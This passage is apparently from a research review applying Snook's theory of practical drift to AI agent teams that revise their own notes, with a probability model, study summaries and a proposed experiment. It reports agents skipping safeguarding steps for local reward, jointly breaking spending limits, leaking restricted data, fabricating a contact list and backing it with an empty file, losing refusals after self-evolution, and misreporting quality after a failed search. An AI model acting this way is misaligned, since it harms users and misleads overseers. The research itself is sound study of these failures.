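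An operator could therefore let agents edit notes about their own work but not any rule that another team relies on. Agents could still reinterpret a locked rule in their notes. For example, the deployment team could stop logging every change without editing the rule that requires it, if a note says that the evening entry counts as logging. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.

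Interlocking rules come from dividing up work, not from psychology, so any operator who splits a job between agent teams will create some. The most reliable remedy is to combine the two interlocking actions into one step. If the deployment tool wrote the log entry as it made the change, there would be no separate logging step to skip, just as the white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades need no daily attention. Reid and colleagues also advise operators to consider whether a fixed workflow could do the job without autonomous agents. A fixed workflow would remove many of the interlocks, but also the flexibility that made agents attractive.

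Practical drift requires a reward for local change, and human weakness seems to matter most for this condition. AWACS controllers saved themselves effort by skipping a hand-over, and Kometer thought that skilled people also improvise because they want to contribute. Writing a six-thousandth log entry takes an agent no more effort than writing the first.

However, a reward can work without anybody feeling it. Bisbey based her model of practical drift on theories about how well a person fits a job, but she left out the person and kept only the gap between what the procedure demands and what the situation demands. Agent teams can have the same gap. If the operator counts completed tasks, every log entry that times out counts against the deployment team, and a note that avoids the entry looks like an improvement. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related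 problem called goal drift, in which an agent puts the objective of its own role above the overall goal through actions that the paper calls locally reasonable. The paper is about wasted effort within a task, but if a team's memory keeps whatever seemed to work, a lapse of this kind could become a procedure.

Operators can change what they reward. Li and colleagues propose that in training, a run that breaks a mandatory rule should drop out of the comparison, so that no gain in speed can make up for the breach. This would deter the deployment team only if somebody checked the log during the day, because by evening the log would contain every change.

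Practical drift requires feedback that stays inside each unit. Each of the shop's two teams gets prompt, accurate feedback on its own change and none on the other's. Rivalry or secrecy can make this worse among people, but it is enough that each team loads only its own notes. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk factor for systems of agents, because the reasoning behind a task is spread over several agents and no single record holds all of it.

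The obvious remedy is to notify every team that relies on a step before a change to that step takes effect. To do this, the operator has to know which teams rely on which steps. An up-to-date list of rules that depend on each other, with a person responsible for each side, would be enough, but Operation Provide Comfort apparently never had one.

*EvoTeam* (2026) describes a system in which agents revise how they work together. A model reviews records of the handoffs between a sender and a recipient and decides whether to create, refine, keep or retire a rule for that pair. It therefore has information from both sides of a handoff, which nobody over northern Iraq routinely had. But it learns only from handoffs that took place, and a rule that two teams need once in two years produces hardly any evidence. The model is instructed to change nothing when evidence is insufficient, which gives some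 protection. However, it may retire a rule that past evidence shows to be redundant, and a precaution can look redundant for a long time. Reviewing one pair at a time is a further limit, because the helicopters' flight details had to pass through the AWACS crew to reach the fighters, a route that involved more than one pair.

**The rarity of the need.** Quiet periods make people complacent, but they arise from the work itself, whether people or agents do it. Agents may shorten them in some cases by working faster. A team that handles ten thousand orders a day will meet a one-in-a-million order about every hundred days. But working faster does not make a fault in the middle of the night more frequent.

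Rehearsal can make rare cases common, and it is easier with agents than with people. An operator can copy both teams with their current notes, stage a 1:40 repair on spare servers, and repeat it every week with little effort. Nobody could do that with two fighter pilots, an AWACS crew and a helicopter detachment. Reid and colleagues recommend planting artificial failures and replayed near misses among the requests that human supervisors have to approve, to see how many they catch. The same method could test one agent team against another. The rehearsal has to use that week's notes, since an out-of-date simulator session did not help the AWACS crew. It also covers only the rare cases that somebody has imagined, and the planners of the fighter sweep had imagined Iraqi jets.

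The mechanism requires each team to predict the others from the written procedure. This doesn't take a false belief. Reddit's package manager had no beliefs, and it was enough that it treated every manual change as a mistake. If an agent's standing instructions contain only the shared rule and its own team's notes, the shared rule is its only basis for predicting the other team unless it asks. According to Reid and colleagues, failing to ask for clarification is one common way agents miscoordinate. They also quote Cemri and colleagues, who describe agents that fail to model what their peers know, need or are about to do.

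Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a booking agent gets a plain-text request for a trip to Sydney. It assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty field for the departure airport makes the agent ask. In the shop, undoing a change could require an entry that only the deployment team can supply. Asking for it takes one message, but people do skip such questions. According to Leveson and colleagues, a policy of saying as little as possible on the radio over Iraq made crews reluctant to clear up ambiguous calls. An operator who penalises agents for every message would make them similarly reluctant to ask.

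Li and colleagues suggest versioned rules, in which each safety-critical rule has an identity, a version number, a scope and an expiry date. Before any critical action, software outside the agents would check that the agent was working from the current version. This would stop an agent that was following a superseded rule. By itself it would not prevent the shop's outage, because both teams hold the current rule and only their notes have changed. A version check compares copies of the written procedure, so it would miss practical drift, in which what units do moves away from that procedure. To catch the evening log entry, the software would also have to check the time of the entry. Li and colleagues' design allows for such tests of the action, but somebody has to write one for each rule.

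Boredom, fatigue and pride may speed up drift in people, but none of the six conditions requires them. This shows only that the mechanism is possible in agent teams. Experiments are needed to show whether agents that are allowed to edit their procedures drop steps that other teams need.

### A rough calculation

Even small rates of change could leave many rules mismatched. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose two teams share an interlocking rule, and each changes its half with chance u in any week. Both halves survive T weeks only if neither team makes a change on any of 2T occasions, so the chance that at least one half has changed is

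1 − (1 − u)^(2T)

With u = 1% and T = 52, this is about 65%. Each team has about a 59% chance of keeping its half for the year, but only about one pair in three will keep both halves.

If the teams need the rule on one working day in 500, the chance that 260 working days pass without a test is 0.998^260, or about 59%. If changes and tests are independent, about 39% of rules will both change and go untested in a year. Six teams that share one rule per pair have 15 rules, so about 6 will change without being tested that year. For twelve teams, the figure is about 25 of 66 rules.

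The 39% is too low in one respect, because it counts only rules that went untested all year. A rule that the teams needed in January and changed in March is also untested in its new form. Including such rules raises the share to nearly half, or about 7 of the 15.

The model counts every change as a mismatch, which makes it too gloomy. Many changes are harmless, and most may be improvements, as Hollnagel argued. Two teams can also change their halves in ways that still fit together. Some rules have a backstop, like the one in the shop, where both teams had to change before anything went wrong. These variations matter a great deal:

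| Assumption | Rules changed | Changed and untested | Out of 15 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half changes with chance 1% a week, one year | 65% | 39% | 6 |
| Only one change in ten matters, one year | 10% | 6% | 1 |
| Harm needs both halves to change, one year | 17% | 10% | 1 or 2 |
| Each half changes with chance 1% a run, 20 runs a day, three days | 70% | 70% | 10 |

The last row shows what happens when agents can revise their notes after every run. At twenty runs a day, a team has a year's worth of weekly opportunities in less than three days, and the chance that anyone needs the rule in that time is well under 1%. Shortcuts might therefore become normal among agents after a single week in which nobody needs the rule, while among people this takes months.

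The model also ignores repairs. Suppose that whenever the teams need a rule, they discover any mismatch and somebody restores the rule. With the weekly figures, mismatches then arise at about 2% a week and are discovered at about 1% a week, so in the long run about two-thirds of the rules are mismatched at any moment. That share depends on the ratio between the two rates. If faster work also made the teams need the rule proportionally more often, the share would stay the same. If they still need it only as often per week as before, nearly all the rules end up mismatched at a hundred runs a week.

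Operators would do better to schedule drills by the number of revisions than by the date. If every drill exposed every mismatch, a weekly drill would keep the share of changed rules at or below 2% for teams that revise once a week. For teams that revise after every run and do a hundred runs a week, 87% of the rules would have changed before the next drill.

Finally, the model treats the changes as independent, but changes made by agents running on the same language model may well not be. One slow log could lead every team to write the same shortcut in the same week. That might help if the shortcuts fit together, but otherwise it could break several rules at once. Using different models would probably not make the changes fully independent. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, which found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they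 give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This finding concerns answers rather than edits to procedures, but it is still a reason to distrust the multiplication, which assumes independence.

### Whether written edits make drift easier to find

Unlike the units in Iraq, agents leave a written trace. When an agent changes its practice by editing a note, the edit can have a date and an author, and the operator can compare it with the previous text. Investigators in 1994 had to rely mostly on testimony. In the shop, anybody could find the day the evening entry began and the failed task that prompted it. A note does not prove what an agent did, since agents do not always follow their instructions, but the server's records could show that.

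Combining sixty log entries into one is sensible, and so is immediately undoing a kind of change that has been a mistake thirty times in a row. A reviewer who judged each edit separately would approve both. Only someone who read the two notes together and knew that one team relies on the other would notice the mismatch.

There need not be much to read. In the fast version of the model, with five shared rules per team and a hundred runs a week, six teams would make about thirty edits a week to their shared rules. One person could compare those with the other teams' notes, but somebody would first have to separate them from all the other edits. The reviewer would also be human. Reid and colleagues warn that people who have to approve a stream of agents' decisions come to trust the output too much, and that repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. The person meant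 to catch the drift could then bring fatigue back into the system.

Software could do the comparison. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes checking agents' stored skills against contracts, which are explicit statements of what a skill depends on. Its test set contains 174 constructed and 107 real cases of drift, such as a moved web address or a new way of logging in. It also includes harmless rewordings, because a checker that flags every rewording would be of little use. In the drift cases, external software had changed, and for the real ones a public registry or list of changes supplied the new facts. A neighbouring team's practice has no such public record, but the team's notes might serve as one.

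A language model could also read all fifteen pairs of notes every night and list the places where one team relies on a step that the other has dropped. Nobody could have done that for the helicopter detachment and the F-15 squadron, because their practices were mostly in people's heads. If agent teams avoid practical drift, such comparisons are a likely reason. They would still require someone to think of setting them up, notes that describe the practice fully, and a model that can recognise a mismatch between two sensible instructions.

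### Two other kinds of drift

Two publications from 2026 describe failures of agent teams that sound like practical drift but work differently. Reid and colleagues write about shared-understanding drift, in which agents in a common environment keep adapting to one another. Their vocabulary, conventions and treatment of files gradually diverge from the facts or from their assigned task, although each agent reasons validly from the information it has.

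Reid and colleagues take their example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the others then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Reid and colleagues define this drift as having no initial error, but their example begins with one. They get around this by saying that one kind of failure set off the other.

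In that case the agents shared a false belief about the world, whereas in practical drift each unit may be right about its own surroundings but wrong about the other unit. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Reid and colleagues recommend checking shared facts against an outside source and marking which files an agent generated and which somebody has verified. These measures would not have saved the payment page, because the rollback team was right that the log had no entry.

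Li and colleagues use the term "constraint drift" for a safety rule's loss of force as it passes through summaries, delegated tasks, messages, tools and records, even if the original prompt still contains the rule. For instance, an agent with permission to inspect a file hands the job to another agent, which treats this as permission to edit the file. The loss can happen within a single task, without a quiet period or a second unit that has its own way of working. In a test of a simulated sales process, *EAIR* (2026) found a comparable loss at the first step, where 137 of 146 summaries left out the manager's expression of uncertainty.

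Li and colleagues also tested part of their remedy on 4,979 recorded runs of agent teams that handled private data. Filtering only the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but 68.8% of runs still leaked data in messages between agents. When they checked every transfer instead, only 5.7% of runs leaked data anywhere. The test replayed old records, so the agents could not respond to the checks. It also left out delegated authority and the pressure to trade rules for results, which is the part of constraint drift closest to what the deployment team did.

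Small changes to the shop's story would turn it into either of these. If the deployment team had passed the logging to another agent with a summary that left out the word "before", that would be constraint drift, and checking each change as it was made would stop it. If both teams had come to regard the evening entry as proper logging, that would be shared-understanding drift. The rollback team would then have waited until evening before treating the change as unlogged, so the repair would have stayed in place overnight. The harm would have come later, perhaps when an auditor needed to know what had changed at 1:40 and found only an entry from six in the evening.

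## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers use "drift" for at least three changes in AI agents. Information can lose detail or certainty as one agent passes it to another. An agent can stray from its task or role during one long conversation. Teams can revise their standing instructions separately until their practices no longer fit together. Only the third is practical drift in Snook's sense, since the other two can happen within an afternoon while everyone's instructions stay the same. But experiments on the other two create some of the six conditions that Snook's mechanism requires, so they can still show how agents behave when a shared rule matters.

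### Passing work on

*EAIR*, a set of simulated company workflows by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, contains the most detailed tests of work passing between agents. In one test, a customer wants an 18% discount on a renewal. At a meeting, a finance manager leans towards supporting it, but the pricing committee that must approve discounts has never heard of the request. Six agents then handle the matter. One summarises the meeting, and others update the customer record, forecast sales and draft an email. A sales agent decides whether to send the email, and another agent handles requests for approval. Only the first agent reads the meeting transcript. The researchers ran the test three times for each combination of ten models (among them GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B) and five versions of the workflow, 150 runs in all.

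Although nearly all the first summaries dropped the manager's hedge, only 3 of 146 misstated whether anyone had approved the discount. That mistake usually first appeared one step later, in the customer record (41 runs). None of the four values in the record's status field meant that one manager liked the idea and nobody had asked the committee. The customer record and the summary disagreed in 50 runs. The agent that had to combine them chose the more definite version in 41 of those runs and never pointed out the contradiction. The Air Tasking Order's "as required" entry for the Black Hawks had a weakness similar to the status field's.

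In 96 of the 150 runs, at least one document on the way to the customer contained an error of this kind. Later agents caught the error in 60 of these runs, 35 of them when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. The customer received a false statement about the approval in 38 runs, two more than the 36 in which an earlier error went uncaught, so in two runs the error probably first appeared in the final email. The number of false emails ranged from one in 15 runs for Grok 4.3 to nine in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2.

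Two changes to the workflow each reduced the number of false emails from nine in 30 runs to five. One moved the end of the sales quarter from 18 days away to 120, which removed the time pressure. This worked partly because agents sent fewer emails, and the number of accurate emails also fell, from 12 to 8. The other change told agents to prefer the less definite version when records disagreed. Agents then sent as many emails as before, and 16 were accurate. When agents had to query the approver, they sent seven false emails. When four fields were added to the customer record, they sent twelve. The researchers suspect that agents took a filled-in approval field as evidence that somebody had checked. With only 30 runs for each version, chance could explain any of these differences from the baseline.

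This test shows a loss of information, not practical drift, because no agent changed its procedure and every run started afresh. Another *EAIR* test comes closer to practical drift because it gives agents a reason to skip a step that protects a shared rule. Five customer service agents deal in turn with the same customer. Each may pay up to 20 dollars in compensation without asking, but the staff handbook limits the total to 40 dollars per customer per quarter. Looking up earlier payments takes six simulated minutes, and most tickets have a target time of six to ten minutes. A payment also raises the agent's satisfaction score. In 47 of 60 runs, several agents together broke the shared limit while each kept to its own, including 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to perform and 26 of 30 under strong pressure.

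The agents' ignorance of one another does not explain this result. The total went over the limit in 48 runs, and in about two-thirds of them the agent whose payment exceeded it already had the earlier total in view. Only one in eight had searched the policy, and only one agent acknowledged the limit. In one run, the billing agent read that the customer had already received 40 dollars and gave 10 more, and the next agent read that the total was 50 and gave 15 more. Letting a team see what its neighbours do may therefore not be enough, because the team also has to know which rule makes those actions relevant.

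In another experiment, an employee's assistant passes a planning question to a specialist agent that can read confidential records. The specialist can ask who wants the information and what that person may see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs (78%). Specialists asked questions in only six runs, always about business matters and never about what the employee was allowed to know. The researchers chose a vulnerable set-up, telling the specialist to trust internal colleagues and answer fully, so 78% is not an estimate for ordinary companies. But the specialists' failure to ask resembles that of the F-15 pilots, who had someone to ask and acted on what they already believed.

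After a simple repair that made each request carry the employee's permissions, none of 20 new runs leaked anything. The check no longer depended on the agents, and an automatic log entry would have the same effect in the online shop. The discount workflow was harder to fix, and 3 of 20 runs still ended in a false email after the repair. Both retests used a single model.

### Long conversations

An agent's conduct can also change while it works on one task. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Drift No More*, looked for signs of this inside the model. They recorded 200 conversations, each among ten agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.5, the main judge, labelled each of 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted. The researchers then measured how closely the agent's hidden state, the numbers a model computes partway through producing its text, matched the agent's task, its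 role and the current state of the shared work. The similarity was about 0.80 in coherent turns and 0.43 in drifted ones, with nearly the same gap for all three.

The study compared good turns with bad ones, so it does not by itself show that agents get worse as a conversation grows. The comparison did suggest a remedy, which was to push the hidden state back towards task, role and shared state as the model was writing. This recovered 0.31 of the lost similarity, while changing the prompt or giving the agent more documents recovered at most 0.03. The method also scored up to 5.7 points higher on memory tests than the strongest memory system the researchers compared it with. It works only with models whose inner workings the operator can read and alter.

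Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, describes something that sounds closer to Snook's theory, such as a routing agent that comes to favour some agents over others and teams that gradually stop agreeing. But Rath did not observe any agents at work. All the figures come from 847 simulated workflows that imitate GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and Rath labels them projections in the tables. In this simulation, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. These numbers follow from Rath's assumptions. The significance tests beside them add nothing, because almost any difference becomes significant with enough simulated runs. The limitations section mentions observation windows of 18 months, but those months are simulated too.

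A supervising agent can reduce straying within a task, though this is harder for a team than for one agent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* reports that an untrained supervisor raised a single agent's scores by an average of 1.84 points across seven sets of questions but lowered the scores of a five-agent team. After training, the supervisor raised the single agent's scores by 6.66 points and the team's by 5.34.

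Neither kind of monitoring would be likely to detect anything wrong in the online shop. The deployment team never strayed from its task or forgot its role, since the evening log entry helped it finish more deployments. A monitor that compares agents with their own task and role would probably rate the team's agents as coherent on every working day, including the night of the repair. The ten agents in Pramanik and colleagues' experiment shared one conversation, so they could see when another agent strayed, whereas the shop's two teams never read each other's notes.

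### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Several experiments have shown that agents can improve by editing their own instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, gave an agent a "playbook" of short notes. After each task, the model reviewed what went well or badly, then added or corrected individual notes. Each note carried a count of how often it had helped or done harm. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 for every step. The playbook beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like email and files, and 8.6% on finance tasks. The agent could learn from feedback from its own work, without being given correct answers.

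That feedback is one-sided in the way practical drift requires. A note that saves the agent time is marked as helpful, but a note that only benefits another team is not, because the benefit never appears in the agent's own results. Zhang and colleagues had no reason to study this, because their agent did not work alongside other teams.

They also found that an agent can lose nearly all its notes in one step. With an older method, in which the model rewrites the whole text each time, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. Such a collapse could erase a shared rule, but unlike practical drift it is sudden, and an operator would probably notice it. Editing notes one at a time prevents the collapse but would presumably also preserve a bad shortcut. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill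 Evolution* (2026) lets the method of note-keeping evolve along with the notes. It reports better training accuracy than Zhang and colleagues' method with 4.8 times fewer practice runs, so revision is likely to take less computation and happen more often.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this kind of learning causes harm. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software problems and recording the strategies that had worked. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the recorded strategies in its instructions, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Ordinary software repairs rarely give an agent a reason to refuse, so the safeguard weakened during work that did not call for it. This is the nearest experimental parallel to Snook's quiet days.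 However, refusing is not an interlocking rule, because an agent can refuse a harmful request without anybody's help.

The same researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent read a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, then received a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had succeeded before, at the expense of the user or the company. GPT-5 did so least often. In the paper's example, a service agent offers refunds nobody has asked for because past refunds had coincided with good ratings. The cases show that agents follow a record that favours a shortcut, but not that they would produce such a record themselves, since the researchers wrote the histories. Shao and colleagues also let a service agent build up its own memory over 100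 simulated rounds and report similar results.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) summarises research in which current models resisted pressure to abandon their goal, but inherited the drift when they continued from a record left by weaker agents. An operator who gives a team a better model but keeps the team's notes might therefore also keep its shortcuts, much as AWACS instructors passed local practice on to each new crew.

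A model and its notes can also become too dependent on each other. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks while its library of skills developed alongside it. Without the library, the agent completed 57.6% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for an agent that had trained without one. The shop has the opposite problem, because its teams adapted separately and failed when they had to work together.

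In a few studies, more than one agent adapts, but each study lacks something essential. *EvoTeam* describes how a team's rules for handing over work can fit one kind of task and fail on another. A rule from diagnostic work told the file-reading agent to report to the planner and finish with an answer. If the team keeps this rule when writing software, it may stop before any agent has written or tested code. This resembles a rare event exposing an old habit, but in *EvoTeam* a single process revises the rules for the whole team.

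In *EvolveMAS* (2026), agents play Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them. The villagers' share of wins fell from 56% to 40% as both sides built up memories. The two sides adapt separately, but they are opponents and meet in every game. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) follows a lead agent as its operator adds new specialist agents. With practice, the lead agent called on more of the specialists a task needed, but became hardly any better at judging which were relevant. The specialists did not revise anything in response. *CoEvolve* (2026) addresses a mismatch between a team's way of dividing work and the memories that support it, again inside one system.

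None of these studies lets several teams revise their instructions without seeing one another's changes and then runs the teams together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists a version of this problem among its research directions: how compatible the norms of one population of agents are with those that emerged in another.

### What agents expect of a partner

The last of the six conditions is that each team predicts what the other will do from the written procedure instead of finding out. *CooperBench* (2026) tests the simpler ability to fit one's work to a partner's. Each of its 600 or more tasks gives two coding agents different features to add to the same software. They work in separate copies, can message each other at any time, and may write code that conflicts. On average, their success rate was 30% lower than when one agent did both jobs. Their situation was easier than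 that of the shop's teams, because they knew they had a partner and that the two features had to work together. The paper dates from January 2026, and newer models may do better.

Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the best-known classification of failures in agent teams, in 2025. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 36.94% of the failures fall in the group called inter-agent misalignment, 41.77% are faults in the specification, and 21.30% are faults in checking the result. It mentions a little over 200 recorded runs, while *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) mentions more than 1,600. Cemri and colleagues probably built the categories from the smaller set and then labelled the larger one.

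*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the failures in the group that makes up more than a third of the total, and not all of them come from false expectations about a partner. Some concern a partner directly, such as failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, but others, such as wandering off the task or acting against one's own reasoning, can happen without one. MAST also includes faults that are present from the start, such as an ambiguous prompt, and does not cover practices that change over months. Even so, Cemri and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Snook's. They expect that better models will not remove all these failures, because an organisation of capable people can also fail badly if its structure is flawed.

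*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that formed their habits separately. In one of its games, an agent can switch a light on or off to tell its partner whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, or it can remove a wall for a guaranteed 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat. This worked with a copy of itself but not with other models, which had no way of knowing the code. Mixed pairs scored well below 5, so the agents would have done better to remove the wall than to rely on a private convention. Unlike in practical drift, there was no written rule, and no agent's procedure changed over time.

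Teams that run on the same model may predict each other more easily. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) put copies of one model into games without any communication and told them that the other players were copies too. It compared their scores with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on by changing alone. Pairs of copies scored above it in most types of game, especially when they had to pick the same action. In larger teams with three actions to choose from, most models scored below it. The deployment and rollback teams might therefore be able to guess each other's habits if they ran on one model. But the players in these games start with identical information, whereas the shop's teams had months of different notes.

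### Evidence that agents converge

By contrast, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that populations of language models settle on shared conventions through repeated interaction, with nobody in charge. A population may also come to favour a particular convention even though its members show no preference when tested alone. So agents can move away from the written procedure and still coordinate, because they all change in the same way. If two teams dealt with each other many times a day, they might replace the written rule with a new one that both follow.

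The process depends on contact, and the shop's teams have hardly any with each other. The agents inside each team work together all the time, so by the same logic they would converge on a convention of their own. Repeated interaction could then make practical drift worse, because each team's habit would become uniform without spreading to the other team. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies networks in which agents meet only their neighbours, and treats memory and the pattern of contact as what determines whether agents agree or split into groups with local norms. The finding about group preferences also means that an operator who tests one agent before deployment may not learn what a team of them will settle on.

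People who oversee agents may not share the agents' conventions either. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people and pairs of language models develop common ways of referring to things, but mixed pairs do not. The researchers conclude that a convention belongs to a pair and not to either member.

In other cases, agents trained separately could work together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained five simulated driving systems independently, and each did about as well in traffic with the others as with copies of itself. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), language models played Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in teams of copies and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that mixed the two scored in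 between, whereas older game-playing systems had done much worse with unfamiliar partners. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

These results make it less likely that separate learning always leads to incompatible habits. Drivers meet other traffic constantly, so a habit that doesn't fit shows up at once. Language models have presumably learned from much of the same text, which would give them many common assumptions about how to play a card game or run a server. But the rollback team could not infer from those assumptions that the log had been slow in the spring and that the deployment team had stopped using it during the day.

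| Experiment | Conditions it creates | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *EAIR*, compensation payments | A shared limit, and a reward for skipping the check that protects it | Lasting changes to procedure, a quiet period |
| Pramanik and colleagues | None clearly, because all the agents share one conversation | Separate units, lasting changes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lasting changes that pay off, with feedback from the agent's own work only | A second team and a rule that links the two |
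| Shao and colleagues | The same, and a safeguard that daily work seldom calls on | A second team and a rule that links the two |
| *EvolveMAS*, Werewolf | Lasting changes on two sides | A common goal, long periods without contact |
| *CooperBench* | Work that has to fit a partner's | Lasting changes, a quiet period |
| *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* | Habits formed apart, and a need to guess the partner's | A written rule, revision over time |

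### An experiment on the whole mechanism

No published experiment appears to create all six conditions together. An experiment that did could use the two teams from the online shop. Both would load the same written procedure, with two interlocking rules. The first is the shop's logging rule (log first, ask before undoing), which fails only if both teams depart from it. The second is a testing rule. The deployment team runs a full test before marking a version as approved, and the rollback team restores approved versions without testing them again. If the deployment team alone departs from this rule, that is enough to cause a failure.

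Each team would first work alone through 200 tasks. The log would fail to respond on one task in twenty, and the full test would be slow. The operator would count only completed tasks. Agents could edit their notes after each task, and nobody would suggest shortcuts. Every task would begin with a new conversation that loads only the written procedure and the notes, and the teams would not pass work to each other during this period. Neither long conversations nor information lost between teams could therefore explain the result.

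The teams would then do their only joint task. The payment page fails at 1:40, the deployment team repairs it, and the rollback team makes its usual check at two o'clock. Later that night, a different fault forces the rollback team to restore an approved version. Researchers would score whether customers can pay at three o'clock and whether the restored version works. They could check both on the servers, without a language model as judge.

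Just before the joint task, the researchers could copy each agent and ask the copy what it expects the other team to have done. The agents doing the task would never see the question, so it could not make them more cautious. Comparing the answers with the other team's records would show whether teams predict each other from the written procedure. In 1994, investigators could only ask about this after the shootdown.

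| Group | During the separate period | Before the joint task | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Agents cannot edit their notes | Nothing | How often the joint task fails anyway |
| Revised apart | Agents edit their notes | Nothing | Whether separate revision does harm |
| Revised in contact | Agents edit their notes and do a joint task after every ten of their own | Nothing | Whether regular contact prevents the harm |
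| Revised, then informed | Agents edit their notes | Each team reads the other's notes | Whether not knowing the other's practice causes the harm |
| Unrelated notes | Agents cannot edit, but load equally long notes on other subjects | Nothing | Whether extra text alone causes the harm |

Since the notes are files, researchers could also combine teams from different groups, pairing a revised deployment team with a frozen rollback team or the reverse. The logging rule should then fail mainly when both teams have revised their notes, while the testing rule should fail whenever the deployment team has revised its own. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a similar grid, in which every agent plays with every other and the joint score shows which habits are compatible. This test would be especially useful for the teams that had regular contact. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that agents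 that train together often develop arbitrary conventions that work only among themselves. If teams did well with the partner they knew and badly with a stranger, they would have replaced the written rule with a private one through contact.

The number of pairs matters more than the number of runs, because running the same two sets of notes again does not show how another pair would have developed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

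n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs. If frozen teams failed in 10% of joint tasks and revised teams in 30%, this comes to about 59. With 30 pairs in each group, the experiment would miss such a difference about half the time. If revised teams failed in only 20% of cases, each group would need about 196 pairs. Sixty pairs with 200 tasks per team come to 24,000 tasks for each group, which is a lot of computing but needs no new technology.

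If agents drift as Snook's theory describes, the revised teams would do better than the frozen ones at their own work and worse at the joint task. Their expectations of each other would also be wrong, and reading the other team's notes would help. If teams instead kept both rules despite the slow log, these rewards would be too weak to move agents off a written procedure. If they dropped the rules but still got through the joint task because the rollback team asked, agents would have avoided failure at a step where the F-15 pilots did not. If teams with unrelated notes failed just as often, the cause would be clutter in their instructions.

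The comparison would be informative only if the frozen teams succeeded most of the time. *CooperBench* suggests they might not, so the researchers would need to adjust the joint task in a pilot study first. Because the researchers would have chosen the slow log and the way of counting success, a positive result would show that separate revision can cause such a failure, but not how often operators create the same conditions unintentionally.

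## Observations of AI agent teams at work

Reports on systems in real use give some idea of whether operators unintentionally create the conditions for practical drift, but the reports have weaknesses of their own. They have no comparison group, because nobody runs a second copy of a factory or software project in which the agents cannot edit their notes. The person describing a system has often built it. Observers also write more readily about serious failures than about successful handovers, so failures probably look more common than they are.

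### Two versions of the same factory

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a platform on which several AI agents analysed factory data. Chethan, who works for Siemens Digital Industries Software, found three gaps while validating the platform. Its main entry point offered agents four tools and its shared gateway offered none, so two agents given the same question produced different kinds of answers. Agents could type machine names freely, so one machine might appear as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". Agents also did not have to use the same version of the definitions, so one could work from version 1 of the station list while another worked from version 2.

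The version gap resembles the two IFF codes over northern Iraq, where the Black Hawks kept using the code for Turkey after crossing the border. In both cases, each side had something that was correct in one place or at one time, and nobody compared the two. The platform's mismatch could be harder to notice. A wrong IFF code may at least result in no reply, but if "S4" means one station in version 1 and a different one in version 2, a search for S4 still returns data that look right. The causes also differ. The helicopter crews had never learned the written procedure for changing codes, while the platform's designers had not provided any rule about versions.

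All three gaps may have existed from the day the platform started. Chethan calls the result "semantic drift" and expects agents' interpretations to move further apart over time, but none of the three observations involves an agent that revised its own instructions. Chethan also mentions no wrong decision caused by the gaps, and describes the version mismatch only as something that could happen. This is therefore not practical drift. But if agents on such a platform did begin to revise their procedures, they could not see one another's definitions and would be unlikely to notice a mismatch.

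Another system that Chethan developed, with a single agent and a simulated factory, shows how hard such an error can be to notice. When a user asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the agent searched for a station called BOND-1, which did not exist; the correct name was S4. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported excellent quality, though that station had the highest rate of reported defects on the line that week.

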